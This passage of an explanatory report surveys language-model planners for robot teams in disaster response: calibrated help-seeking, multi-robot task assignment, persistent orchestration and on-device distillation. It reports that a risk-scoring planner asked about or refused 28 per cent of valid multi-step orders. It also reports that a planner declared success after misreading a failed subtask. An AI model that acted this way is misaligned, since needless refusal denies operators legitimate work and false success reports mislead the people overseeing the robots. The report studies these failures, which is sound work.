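*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to robots in a system called KnowNo, one of the remedies that the Army researchers criticised. In one test, a wheeled robot with an arm works in an office kitchen. The language model reads a list of the objects in front of the robot and the person's order, and writes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", then shuffles the five and labels each with a letter. The model has to answer with a single letter, and the software checks the probability the model gave to each one. It discards every option whose probability falls below a threshold. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses.

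The letters matter because a long sentence tends to get a lower probability than a short one, whatever it means. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot asked for help with every order that gave a vague number, such as "a few blocks". When they scored letters, it asked for help with 79 per cent of those orders.

The threshold comes from a set of calibration cases, which are typical orders for which a person has marked the correct option. Suppose engineers collect *N* = 20 cases and permit an error rate of *ε* = 0.15, so that the robot should be right at least 85 per cent of the time. For each case they calculate

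nonconformity score = 1 − the model's score for the correct option

which is high when the model gave the correct option a low score. They put the 20 results in ascending order and take the one in position

*k* = (*N* + 1) × (1 − *ε*), rounded up

Here 21 × 0.85 = 17.85, so *k* is 18. If the 18th smallest nonconformity score is 0.70, the threshold is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. Both orders in the table come from the kitchen tests, but the scores are made up for illustration.

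| Order | Options and scores | At least 0.30 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me a Coke" | bring the Coke 0.92; bring the Pepsi 0.04; bring the tea 0.02; put the Coke in the top drawer 0.01; not listed 0.01 | one option | the robot brings the Coke |
| "Put the Coke in the drawer" | top drawer 0.47; bottom drawer 0.38; pick up the Coke 0.09; not listed 0.04; pick up the Pepsi 0.02 | two options | the robot asks which drawer |

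A new order brings the number of cases to 21. If it is the same kind of order as the other 20, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has an 18 in 21 chance (about 86 per cent) of being among the lowest 18. When it is, the correct option clears the threshold, and the robot either carries it out or offers it to the person. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, but a worse model leads to a lower threshold, so more options clear it and the robot asks for help more often.

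The 86 per cent is an average over all the sets of 20 cases that the engineers might have collected. A set could happen to contain easy cases, and with about one set in a hundred the true rate would be 64 per cent or lower. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a slightly stricter threshold, so that 99 sets in 100 would reach the target. Marking the correct answers took about an hour and a half for single-step orders and four hours for longer tasks.

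### Missions with several steps

KnowNo calibrates on whole missions, because with an 85 per cent guarantee for each step, errors would add up over a long mission. Each mission's score is the lowest score the model gave to the correct option at any step. If the correct options scored 0.95, 0.40 and 0.85, the mission's score is 0.40 and its nonconformity score is 0.60. The engineers rank the missions as before and apply the resulting threshold at every step. If the lowest-scoring correct option clears the threshold, all the others do too, so the 85 per cent guarantee applies to the whole mission. Longer missions have more chances of a low score, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more questions.

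Ren and colleagues tested whether a robot can tell when to ask for help. Their robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, though the model knew only some of them. They also tested single-step orders in an office kitchen.

| Test | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Completed if the robot never asked | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 38% | 58% |
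| Office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 51% | 67% |

The plans met both targets. With a simpler rule, which adds up the highest scores until they pass a chosen total, the robot had to ask for help at 72 per cent of steps in the food test and 81 per cent in the kitchen to produce as many correct plans. The rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous orders. In the kitchen, the robot planned 87 per cent of the tasks correctly but completed only 76 per cent, because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not the arm's ability to perform it.

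KnowNo did much worse on harder tasks in an independent test. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) first repeated its kitchen experiment as a text exercise and got similar results. They then wrote 1,000 pairs of more difficult kitchen tasks, with one clear and one ambiguous task in each pair. For example, the clear task might specify "a ceramic mug" and the ambiguous one only "a mug" when there are several. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, KnowNo never asked a question. With two small Llama models, it asked about half the time on both clear and ambiguous tasks.

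These results are hard to reconcile with the theory, since overconfident models should have led to a lower threshold and more questions. The way questions were counted may explain part of the mismatch. Ivanova and colleagues recorded a question only when more than one option remained, whereas a robot following Ren's rule would also ask when no options remained. They also judged answers by keywords. Current models may do better than the old ones tested, but the test shows that a rescue service could not use KnowNo's published success rates to predict performance on its own orders.

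### A team that takes turns

If each robot can choose among 28 actions, two robots have 784 possible combinations and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹, far too many for a model to score. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) avoids this with S-ATLAS, in which the robots choose one after another. Each robot's language model is given the earlier robots' choices and scores only that robot's 28 actions. The threshold is calculated from whole team missions, so each mission's score is that of the weakest decision by any robot at any step.

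When more than one action passes the threshold, the robots can choose again in a different order before asking the operator for help. In one example, a bottle of water was in a closed fridge, and the first robot's remaining options were going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When another robot chose first, the only remaining option was going to the fridge. Reordering removed the need to ask in two of the five cases Wang and colleagues tried.

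S-ATLAS was tested on 110 simulated household missions with 1 to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5 and a target of 90 per cent correct plans, 94.6 per cent of plans were correct, and the robots needed a person's help with 4.4 per cent of decisions. With a target of 95 per cent, 96.6 per cent of plans were correct, and the robots needed help with 8.1 per cent of decisions. At the higher target, a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, needed help with 15.6 per cent of decisions, and the older Llama 2 7B with 40 per cent.

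Taking turns also reduced the number of questions. With two robots, Llama 3 8B and a target of 90 per cent, S-ATLAS needed help with 8 per cent of decisions, compared with 30 per cent for a version that scored every pair of actions. But these robots worked in a house where every object was known and stayed put, and no action failed.

### What the guarantee depends on

The 18-in-21 argument works only if the new order is like the calibration cases, and at a new disaster it probably won't be. The engineers may have calibrated the robot in an office park using their own orders, while a fire officer at a collapsed clinic words orders differently. Suppose the correct action is "inspect the stairwell from outside", but the model, for lack of similar examples, scores it at 0.15 and "enter the stairwell" at 0.75. With a threshold of 0.30, only the wrong action remains, and the robot goes in without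 asking. The operator would have no sign that the 85 per cent no longer applied.

A team could calibrate again on site. At the speed Ren and colleagues worked, marking 20 single-step orders would take about five minutes. Finding 20 representative orders is harder, because nobody knows in the first hour what the team will need by the sixth. Stricter targets also need more cases. A permitted error of 1 per cent requires at least 99, because with fewer, the formula gives a *k* larger than the number of scores.

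Calibration can also give more weight to the cases that most resemble the new order. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing the meaning of the prompts. When the subject changed on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, its results came closer to the target than the standard method's. Nobody has shown that it works for robots, and weighting can't do much if none of the old cases resembles a collapsed building. Wang and colleagues mention a more cautious variant, which holds for any conditions within a set distance of the calibration cases, but someone would still have to estimate how much conditions after an earthquake differ from those in an office park.

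The most encouraging evidence on changed conditions comes from a small experiment. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a very small model, Gemma3-1B, to ask fewer needless questions. Training penalised a wrong option for clearing the threshold only when the correct option also cleared it. They trained and calibrated the model on a grid of keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on 80 missions in a smaller grid of traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. With a target of 95 per cent and no recalibration, 98.1 per cent of missions succeeded, and the model needed help at 6 per cent of steps, compared with 11.7 per cent after ordinary training. Only the layout and objects had changed, though, and the robot had the same six actions, such as "turn left" and "pick up", and the same four kinds of task.

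The correct action also has to be on the list. KnowNo's "not listed" option is meant to catch omissions, but the model still has to give it a high enough score. Omissions are common for teams. When GPT-3.5 had to propose four joint actions for the whole team, at least one was valid at 95 per cent of steps with one robot, 48 per cent with three and 20 per cent with ten. Asking for up to ten proposals did not help with three robots. S-ATLAS avoids this problem by scoring every action the robots can perform, but this is possible only when the objects are already known. Even a complete list of a robot's behaviours may lack the right answer, which in the stairwell might be to wait for a structural engineer.

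KnowNo also assumes that the list of objects is correct, a form of the known-world assumption. In its own tests, the camera software often confused dark toy foods such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so Ren and colleagues stopped putting them on the table together. A rescue team can't choose which objects the robot will see. If the software mistakes a puddle for a person, as it did in Ravichandran's trials, the model may give "go to the person" a high score, and the robot won't ask for help.

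Asking for help works only if the operator answers correctly, and after a disaster the operator may know no more than the robot about which stairwell is safe. The error rate is also an average over all orders, so if nine in ten are routine and the robot gets all of those right, it can get every dangerous one wrong and still meet a 90 per cent success target. A rescue service could calibrate separately for dangerous orders, but it would need enough examples of them.

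### Execute, clarify or reject

KnowNo lets a robot act or ask, but some orders are simply mistaken. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, from 2026, adds the option of refusing. Before any planning starts, a language model reads the order and a summary of the map, and gives three scores from 0 to 1:

- ambiguity (*a*), for an order such as "go to the chair" when there are several chairs;
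- hallucination (*h*), for an order that mentions something not on the map, such as a piano;
- conflict (*c*), for an impossible combination, such as a refrigerator in the bedroom.

Ordinary code then calculates the overall risk, *R* = 0.30*a* + 0.40*h* + 0.30*c*. It rejects the order if *h* is above 0.80 or *c* is above 0.85, and asks for clarification if *a* is above 0.40. Otherwise, it approves the order if *R* is at most 0.30, asks for clarification if *R* is between 0.30 and 0.70, and rejects the order if *R* is higher. The separate limits catch serious problems that averaging can hide. For example, an order to go to a missing piano might score 0.9 for hallucination and 0 for the rest. *R* would be only 0.36, which would lead to a request for clarification, but the code rejects the order because *h* is above 0.80.

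The test used GPT-5.4-mini and 206 orders in a simulated flat. The table compares the method with a plain planner, in which the same model reads the map and decides for itself.

| Measure | With risk scores | Plain planner |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about ambiguous orders | 87.8% | 78.0% |
| Rejected conflicting orders | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Rejected orders about missing things | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| Correct decision, all orders | 84.0% | 85.0% |
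| Correct plan, valid multi-step orders | 42.6% | 80.3% |

The risk scores made the robot better at spotting bad orders, but it also asked about or refused 28 per cent of the valid multi-step ones. A third version, which let the model look things up on the map, was best at rejecting orders that involved missing things, at 92.5 per cent. The thresholds have no statistical guarantee, because the researchers chose them by trial on a small set of examples.

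The rule about missing things would cause trouble in a disaster. If an operator orders a robot to a field hospital that opened an hour ago, the code will reject the order because the hospital isn't on the map. SPINE's planner would more usefully propose exploring to find it. A rescue version would need to distinguish things that can't be there from things that nobody has mapped yet.

### How many questions an hour?

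Every question takes some of the operator's time, and the total grows with the team:

questions per hour = robots × decisions per robot per hour × share of decisions that lead to a question

None of these studies measured how many decisions a field robot makes in an hour. SPINE's outdoor missions averaged 19 minutes and involved two to eight subtasks, so 12 decisions an hour is a reasonable assumption. The table combines this figure with the question rates from the trials.

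| Trial | Decisions with a question | 1 robot | 4 robots | 10 robots | 15 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-ATLAS, GPT-3.5, 90% target | 4.4% | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| S-ATLAS, GPT-3.5, 95% target | 8.1% | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| S-ATLAS, Llama 3 8B, 95% target | 15.6% | 2 | 7 | 19 | 28 |
| S-ATLAS, Llama 2 7B, 95% target | 40% | 5 | 19 | 48 | 72 |
| KnowNo, office kitchen, 85% target | 67% | 8 | 32 | 80 | 121 |

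If the operator needs a minute per request to look at the picture, check the map and reply, four robots in the top row take up about two minutes of each hour. Four robots in the bottom row take up 32 minutes, and ten would take up 80, which is impossible. The choice of model and the clarity of the orders therefore matter as much as the number of robots. Disaster orders are probably less clear than the household missions in the S-ATLAS trials. Some of the decisions in those trials were also easy because they concerned robots with nothing left to do.

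The number of questions may also grow faster than the table suggests. A bigger team makes more decisions per mission, and each decision is another chance of a low score. Keeping the same mission success rate then requires a lower threshold, so each robot asks more often. A lower target success rate would reduce the questions, but more missions would fail.

The questions won't arrive at even intervals either. If 48 an hour came at random and each took a minute to answer, more than half the time another would arrive before the operator had finished, and a robot would have to wait. In the storm they would come in clusters, because a fallen bridge affects every robot whose route crosses it. The planner could shrink these clusters by grouping questions with the same cause, so that the operator reports the fallen bridge once and the answer goes into the map for the whole team.

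## Can one model direct several robots at once?

Once the operator's answer about the fallen bridge is on a shared map, a planner can use it for every robot. But planning for a team is harder than planning for one robot, because the planner has to match each step to a robot that can do it, hold back steps that depend on another robot's work, and keep two robots from blocking the same track. A plan can also go out of date within minutes as the robots move and find things.

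Sometimes no robot can do the job alone. In *COHERENT*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe moving an apple from a low coffee table to a high dining table. The robot dog can grab the apple but can't reach the high table. The drone can carry the apple but has no gripper, and the robot arm at the dining table can't move around the room. So the dog puts the apple on the drone, the drone flies it across, and the arm takes it off, and the plan fails if any of the three starts early.

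### One model or one for each robot

A single language model can plan for the whole team, or each robot can have its own model that exchanges messages with the others. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) compared four arrangements in simulated warehouse jobs, such as moving boxes across a grid, with 4 to 32 robots.

| Arrangement | How the team settles its next actions |
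|---|---|
| Central model | one model chooses an action for every robot |
| Discussion | each robot's model comments in turn until one of them issues a joint plan |
| Discussion of a draft | a central model writes a first plan, and the robots' models then discuss it |
| Central model with feedback | a central model plans, each robot's model can object to its own action, and the central model revises the plan until none objects |

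The central model with feedback had the highest success rate and the shortest plans. Discussion between models had the lowest success rate and used the most text, because the models often repeated one another or kept proposing the same action. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems*, a survey by Li, An and colleagues (2025), reports that in teams of six or fewer, a central model without feedback did about as well as one with feedback but needed more steps. The model without feedback fell behind in larger teams and on more complex jobs.

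Two features of the test put discussion between models at a disadvantage. The 2023 models could take in only a few thousand words at a time, and a conversation that ran past the limit counted as a failure. Newer models can take in far more text, but they could still repeat one another. Every model was also given complete information about the warehouse, so the models had no new information to share. After a storm, one robot may have information that the others lack, such as that a road is gone.

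*LLaMAR* (Morrison Orozco, Navak and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in an unfamiliar environment. Its central planner was divided into four model roles, which proposed subtasks, chose actions for all the robots, diagnosed failures from camera images and checked whether subtasks were complete. With two simulated robots doing household chores, it completed 66 per cent of tasks, compared with 25 per cent for CoELA, in which each robot has its own model. The comparison is a little unfair to CoELA, because the researchers removed the outside help that had narrowed its list of possible actions, which made the list very long.

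The effect of adding robots depended on the task. In a simulated search and rescue with spreading fires, success rose from 28 per cent with one robot to 68 per cent with three and 74 per cent with five. In the household tasks it peaked at 70 per cent with three robots and fell to 62 per cent with five, because the robots got in one another's way. A collapsed building would probably be more like the household setting than the open search area.

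COHERENT also uses a central model with feedback. The central model assigns one subtask to one robot, whose own model picks an action and reports whether it worked. On 40 simulated tasks in homes, a shop and a restaurant, COHERENT succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for a central planner without this feedback, and 60 and 37.5 per cent for two versions in which the robots conferred. In these tests, feedback made a bigger difference than the choice between a central model and a discussion.

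### Who goes where

SPINE-HT also has one central model, but it uses ordinary code for the checking that COHERENT leaves to the robots' models. The model's plan is a dependency graph, a diagram with a point for each subtask and an arrow from each subtask to any other that must wait for it. In one outdoor mission, the team had to find a chemical barrel, deliver a containment package to it and block the road to traffic. An arrow would run from finding the barrel to delivering the package. Blocking the road has no arrow pointing to it, so a robot can start that immediately. The graph must not contain a loop, because two subtasks that each waited for the other would never start.

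After the validator checks the subtasks, the optimiser assigns those that are ready so as to minimise the total of *C* × *X*, which is in effect the distance the robots travel, as in the earlier example of the school and the farm. SPINE-HT sets *C* to 1,000 for a job that a robot can't do. When there are more robots than jobs, it adds "idle" subtasks so that every robot still gets exactly one subtask.

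Suppose that the drone has spotted a crushed car in the storm, and a road needs to be blocked at a crossroads. The model specifies that any robot with a camera can inspect the car and any ground robot can block the crossroads. The Jackal is on the ridge, relaying radio. The distances and the idle cost of 500 are made up for illustration.

| Robot | Inspect the car | Block the crossroads | Stay idle |
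|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | 90 | 60 | 500 |
| Husky | 1,000 (no camera) | 200 | 500 |
| Jackal | 300 | 150 | 500 |

Four assignments get both jobs done:

- Spot inspects, the Jackal blocks, the Husky idles: 90 + 150 + 500 = 740
- Spot inspects, the Husky blocks, the Jackal idles: 90 + 200 + 500 = 790
- Spot blocks, the Jackal inspects, the Husky idles: 60 + 300 + 500 = 860
- the Husky blocks, the Jackal inspects, Spot idles: 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000

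The optimiser picks the first assignment. Spot correctly goes to the car, although the crossroads is nearer, but the Jackal leaves the ridge and takes the radio relay with it. The formula doesn't account for the Jackal being useful where it stands. The language model can prevent this by asking for the Husky at the crossroads, which raises the cost of that job to 1,000 for the other two robots and gives the second assignment the lowest total cost. So the optimiser gives the best answer only if the model has asked for the right robots.

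The figure of 1,000 also limits the size of the site. If a real trip were longer than 1,000 metres, an impossible job could rank ahead of a possible one, so engineers would have to raise the figure.

### Forty missions

Ravichandran and colleagues compared SPINE-HT with COHERENT on 24 simulated missions, giving both planners the same robot behaviours. Some missions mainly tested whether the planner could work out the subtasks, some whether it used the right robots, and some whether it could explore beyond its map. The researchers also compared both planners with an expert who gave step-by-step instructions and chose the best robot for each step.

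| Type of mission | Success, SPINE-HT | Success, COHERENT | Subtasks relative to expert, SPINE-HT | Subtasks relative to expert, COHERENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out subtasks | 100% | 37.5% | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Using the right robots | 75% | 37.5% | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| Exploring | 100% | 50% | 1.2 | 2.5 |

COHERENT used so many subtasks partly because it moved one robot at a time, from one place on the map to the next, instead of sending several robots straight to their destinations. It also asked robots to interpret pictures when they had no software for it. In one mission, two robots had to deliver a heavy package to an ambulance parked near one of two buildings. COHERENT kept the robot carrying the package still until the other robot had found the ambulance. SPINE-HT sent both to search, the slow carrier near the closer building and the faster robot near the farther one. When the faster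 robot found the ambulance, the carrier set off to deliver the package.

On the missions about using the right robots, COHERENT gave 87 per cent of subtasks to the best robot, slightly more than SPINE-HT's 84 per cent. But COHERENT's success rate fell from 97.5 per cent on its developers' indoor tasks to 50 per cent or less on another group's outdoor ones, which may be the more important result. SPINE-HT has not yet been tested on tasks designed by another group, and its success rate could fall in the same way.

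In a small outdoor trial, SPINE-HT completed 14 of 16 missions. It needed 1.15 times as many subtasks as the expert and gave 81 per cent of them to the best robot for the job. Seven missions used two robots, seven used three, and two used all four. The robots "delivered" packages by driving them to the right place and did not have to handle anything.

In one of the four-robot missions, the operator reported a chemical barrel near people and asked for communications, a map and a report. The planner sent the Jackal to relay radio, the Husky to the rough ground and the drone to map the distant area, all at the same time. The Jackal came across a person on the way, and the drone added new stretches of road to the map. The next plan had Spot map one of these stretches and then check the person for signs of harm. Spot found the barrel at the first stop, and the planner moved inspecting it to the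 front of Spot's list because the order had mentioned a barrel, so the person apparently had to wait. A rescue team might well have wanted Spot to check the person first, but no rule covered the choice.

*Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* describes an earlier system from the same laboratory, in which one drone makes a map for one ground robot. When sent to investigate a chemical spill about 100 metres away, the ground robot failed in all three attempts without a map. It succeeded in five of six attempts with the drone's map, and in all three with a full map made from satellite images. The system can run several ground robots, but it does not coordinate them, so two could go to the same barrel.

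### What happens without each part

Ravichandran and colleagues removed parts of SPINE-HT one at a time and repeated six missions. When they removed the optimiser and the language model chose the robots itself, all six missions still succeeded, but the share of subtasks that went to the best robot fell from 90 to 80 per cent. When the model had to list subtasks without first writing out its reasoning, five of the six missions succeeded and the share fell to 69 per cent.

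Without feedback from the robots, no mission succeeded. The model had to write the whole plan at the start, before anybody knew where the barrel or the ambulance was, so the result reflects the nature of the missions as much as the planner's ability. But most disaster missions also start without this kind of information. The optimiser saves time, but the missions cannot succeed without reports from the robots.

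Feedback helps only if the model interprets it correctly. In one of the two kinds of failure described earlier, the model can't replace a rejected destination. An operator would notice this because the robots stop and the software reports that it has no plan. In the other, the model misread a report of a failed subtask and declared success, which looks like a finished job. The validator checks whether robots can carry out a subtask, but not whether the subtasks achieve what the operator asked for. Ravichandran and colleagues describe checking the latter as an open research problem.

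### Jobs that need two robots

SPINE-HT never gives one subtask to two robots, so it could not have two of them lift a beam together. *PIP-LLM* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets robots share a subtask. A language model turns the order into a PDDL problem for the whole team, without naming any robots, and a classical planner solves it. For each step, an optimiser then picks a group of robots whose combined skills are at least what the step requires. If a stretcher needs a lifting capacity of 80 kilograms, robots that can lift 50 and 40 are enough together. The optimiser first minimises the longest distance any one robot travels, and then the total distance.

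In a rescue, it is often better to minimise the longest distance any one robot travels than the total distance. SPINE-HT's formula ranks trips of 10 and 250 metres (260 in all) above two trips of 150 metres (300 in all), although the second pair would finish sooner if the robots moved at the same speed. Adding up the robots' skills makes sense for weight, but two robots that can each climb a 20-centimetre kerb can't climb a 40-centimetre one together.

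With GPT-4o, PIP-LLM completed 93 per cent of simulated household jobs that any of the robots could do, 87 per cent of those that needed particular robots or several at once, and 68 per cent of vaguely worded ones. The best rival scored 93, 78 and 52 per cent. The simulator can't show two robots lifting one object, so the researchers checked those plans by hand. PIP-LLM also directed 12 simulated warehouse robots, and for eight of ten kinds of order it succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. It did worse on two orders with deliberate spelling mistakes, sometimes treating "prodcut3" as a new product. Shi and colleagues demonstrated it on real hardware only with three robots pushing boxes. PIP-LLM also assumes that the world is closed and unchanging, which isn't true after a storm.

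*A Hierarchical LLM-Based Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Orchestration* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for power plants, which comes closer to dangerous work. A language model on a local computer directs three robots. One uses its two arms to open electrical panels, one drives around the building, and one fetches tools from drawers. Safety rules prohibit such experiments in working plants, so the researchers used a mock-up on one floor of a building.

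The model planned correctly for 55 of 60 commands (91.7 per cent), including 11 of the 15 that gave a general goal without the steps. When the researchers described the building in ordinary prose instead of a structured list, with the same facts, it planned correctly for 85 per cent of all commands and 8 of the 15 general goals. Some of the remaining mistakes were loops, in which the model sent a robot back to the same place or repeated an action because it failed to produce a suitable next step. A validator that checked each step separately would not catch such a loop, since every step in it is valid. These scores cover only the plans. The two-armed robot, tested separately, opened the panel door in all 20 attempts but switched off the power in only 16.

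### A fire that keeps spreading

All the missions so far end once a task is done, such as finding a barrel or delivering a package. In a fire or a flood, people keep moving and the danger keeps spreading, so a street that was empty an hour ago may not be empty now. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of mission for nearly 14 hours in a city of 100 squares, each 250 metres across. Fire breaks out in two squares and spreads. Fourteen groups of one to four people appear at different times and move along the streets, and the robots have to escort them to a safe zone before the fire reaches them or time runs out. Drones see more of the city but can miss people, and the software then records the square as clear.

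Their planner starts from SPINE-HT and makes three changes:

- Instead of the whole history of the mission, the model receives a fresh summary of the current state each time it plans.
- The model can hand some drones over to a separate program that keeps patrolling the city and needs no further instructions.
- The summary includes the age of the information about each square. The software calls the model again whenever a task fails, the robots finish their tasks or something important changes on the map.

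Mendoza and colleagues compared this planner with the methods of SPINE-HT and CoMuRoS. *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) introduced CoMuRoS, in which a central model assigns the tasks, and a model on each robot writes the code to carry them out and judges whether what the robot notices matters to the mission. The last two rows show the new planner with one part changed.

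| Planner | People rescued | Average time to rescue | Calls to the model | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New planner | 98% | 2.8 hours | 32 | 0.41 |
| SPINE-HT's method | 89% | 3.0 hours | 34 | 2.40 |
| CoMuRoS's method | 32.5% | 2.5 hours | 14 | 0.45 |
| New planner with full history | 83% | 2.9 hours | 26 | 1.16 |
| New planner without the patrol program | 93% | 2.3 hours | 62 | 0.89 |

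CoMuRoS's average rescue time was short only because it excludes the people CoMuRoS failed to rescue. Its planner usually sent the fast drones to escort people it had already found, which left fewer drones searching. The software called the model only when a robot noticed something relevant or a task failed, and the few robots still searching found little new. When the model did plan, its reasoning repeatedly treated exploration as finished because the team had already seen every square once. Explicitly telling the model that a fire was spreading and that people were leaving their homes did not fix this.

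The new planner made the same mistake when Mendoza and colleagues removed the ages of the observations from its summary. Because no square remained unobserved, the model released the drones for other work, and the team never found the last group. With the ages included, the summary showed that the oldest information was more than five hours old. The model put all three drones back on patrol, and they found the group.

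SPINE-HT's method did much better than CoMuRoS's, but it is also designed for missions that end. Under the original system's standing instructions, the model must not repeat completed tasks and must stop when it has finished all reasonable ones. These rules suit a survey of storm damage but not a fire, where the planner has to allow for search results going out of date.

The new planner rescued fewer people when it received the full history of events, perhaps because old reports of people who had since moved distracted it. With the summary, it handled one such case well. Two squares where the team had reported people turned out to be empty, and two people appeared in a square nearby. The model cancelled an escort already under way, ordered a search around both empty squares and sent a robot to the two people.

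The margin over SPINE-HT's method is less certain than the one over CoMuRoS's. There were only five runs, and the fire spread the same way in each. With about 35 people in a run, the difference between 98 and 89 per cent is about three people, or roughly one group. Mendoza and colleagues wrote their own versions of both rival methods for the simulator. They removed CoMuRoS's direct chat with people and its models' judgements of what matters, so the 32.5 per cent is a result for its way of deciding when to plan, not for the complete system.

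The robots were all simulated. They could add what they saw to a shared map throughout the mission, and the planner used a large online model. A real city fire could cut off access to both the map and the model by destroying the phone masts and power lines they depend on.

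## Can the planner run when the network is down?

Most of the planners described so far rely on a large model in a data centre, so a robot that loses its connection cannot get a new plan. According to *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024), a constant online connection is impractical in hazardous places with poor or damaged infrastructure, which is where rescue teams work. Putting the model on the robot would remove the need for a connection, but the strongest models are far too big.

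### How much memory a model needs

A model's parameters normally have to fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run it, so a rough minimum is

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. Rounding to 8 or 4 bits saves memory but can make the model less accurate.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
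|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB |
| A 14B model | 14 billion | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |

DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download, came out in January 2025 and is no longer among the strongest, but it gives an idea of the scale of hardware involved. In *DeepSeek-R1 Now Live With NVIDIA NIM*, Pounds describes running it at 8-bit precision on a server with eight H200s, a type of data-centre GPU. The computing vendor HPC-AI puts their combined memory at more than 1,100 GB.

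A GPU on a robot has between 5 and 20 GB of memory, according to Ravichandran and colleagues. Their Jackal ground robot carries a 20 GB GPU, and their drone has a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer made for robots. Even at 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 would need about 17 times the Jackal's GPU memory. Other software also needs some of that memory. OpenVLA, a model that turns camera pictures directly into robot movements, needs about 15 GB, according to *On-Device Robotic Planning* (2026).

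The formula gives only the minimum memory. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran small planners on a Jetson AGX Orin, a larger computer in the same family. A 4-bit model with 4 billion parameters used up to 3.89 GB, nearly twice the 2 GB that the formula gives, and one with 14 billion used 11.5 GB instead of 7 GB. The extra memory probably holds the text that the model is reading and writing. Energy is less of a problem. The smaller model used 316 joules per plan, so twelve plans an hour would use about one watt-hour, a small fraction of a phone battery's capacity, in addition to what the computer uses while idle.

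### Bringing a network along

The University of Pennsylvania group had to bring its own network to the ground trials with GPT-4o. The robots communicated through mesh radios, which pass data from one to the next. The researchers added relay radios to extend the range and connected the mesh to the internet through 5G or, at isolated sites, by satellite. Carrying the relays to good positions and giving the robots radio frequencies that didn't overlap took time. A lost connection still contributed to the failures on the longest mission.

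A rescue team would have a harder job, because it may have to set up the relays before it knows where the robots will need to go. The 5G link also depends on phone masts that may be down. A satellite link doesn't need the masts, but it only reaches the base, and the mesh still has to carry the signal into the rubble. Sending the Jackal to the ridge as a relay solves part of this, if the planner sends it before the others drive out of range.

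### Learning from a larger model's plans

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. In their first attempt, Ravichandran and colleagues had GPT-4o invent missions for maps from earlier trials and had SPINE, also running on GPT-4o, plan them. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on the results. GPT-4o planned all eleven test missions correctly, the distilled model planned eight, and the original small model planned one. The missions needed only short plans, because the training data contained no long ones.

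The drone that confused the two car parks was running the distilled model. The model also had trouble with missions that needed several rounds of planning, and often failed to respond properly when the map changed. In one test, the operator wanted to find the areas a drone could not see from the air. GPT-4o picked a building interior and some tree cover, and planned to visit and map both. The distilled model added an open field to the list, left out the mapping, and ended by telling the operator that the drone should go to these places. The original small model headed for a car park.

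Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention*, presented a more thorough method called PRISM. It needs no robot, simulator or hand-labelled examples:

1. GPT-4o invents a place, written as a text map, and missions that make sense there.
2. The software hides a random part of the map. GPT-4o, acting as the planner, chooses an action, and the software reveals what a robot would have found by taking it. This continues until GPT-4o reports that the mission is complete.
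3. The software discards any mission that GPT-4o didn't finish within a set number of rounds.
4. The small model trains on the rest. For every round, training raises the probability that it gives to GPT-4o's action, given the mission and everything found up to that point.

The researchers tested PRISM with three planners, using 3,200 training examples for SPINE and fewer for the other two.

| Planner and tasks | Small model | After PRISM | GPT-4o |
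|---|---|---|---|
| SPINE, mapping and exploring | 13.5% | 92.0% | 98.1% |
| SayCan, moving blocks and bowls in simulation | 10.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLM-Planner, household chores in simulation | 1.8% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

PRISM raised the small model's success rate from between 10 and 20 per cent of GPT-4o's to over 93 per cent of GPT-4o's. On the household chores, however, the distilled model still failed about 84 per cent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o.

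In mapped surroundings, the distilled model with SPINE matched GPT-4o on explicit orders, such as "inspect the desk". It succeeded on 90 per cent of vague orders, such as "find a place to work", and GPT-4o succeeded on all of them. When the robot had to explore beyond its map, the distilled model succeeded on 87.5 per cent of explicit orders and 75 per cent of vague ones, against 100 and 83.3 per cent for GPT-4o. "Survey for damage" after a storm is a vague order with an incomplete map, so the 75 per cent figure is probably the most relevant, although it comes from only a handful of tasks.

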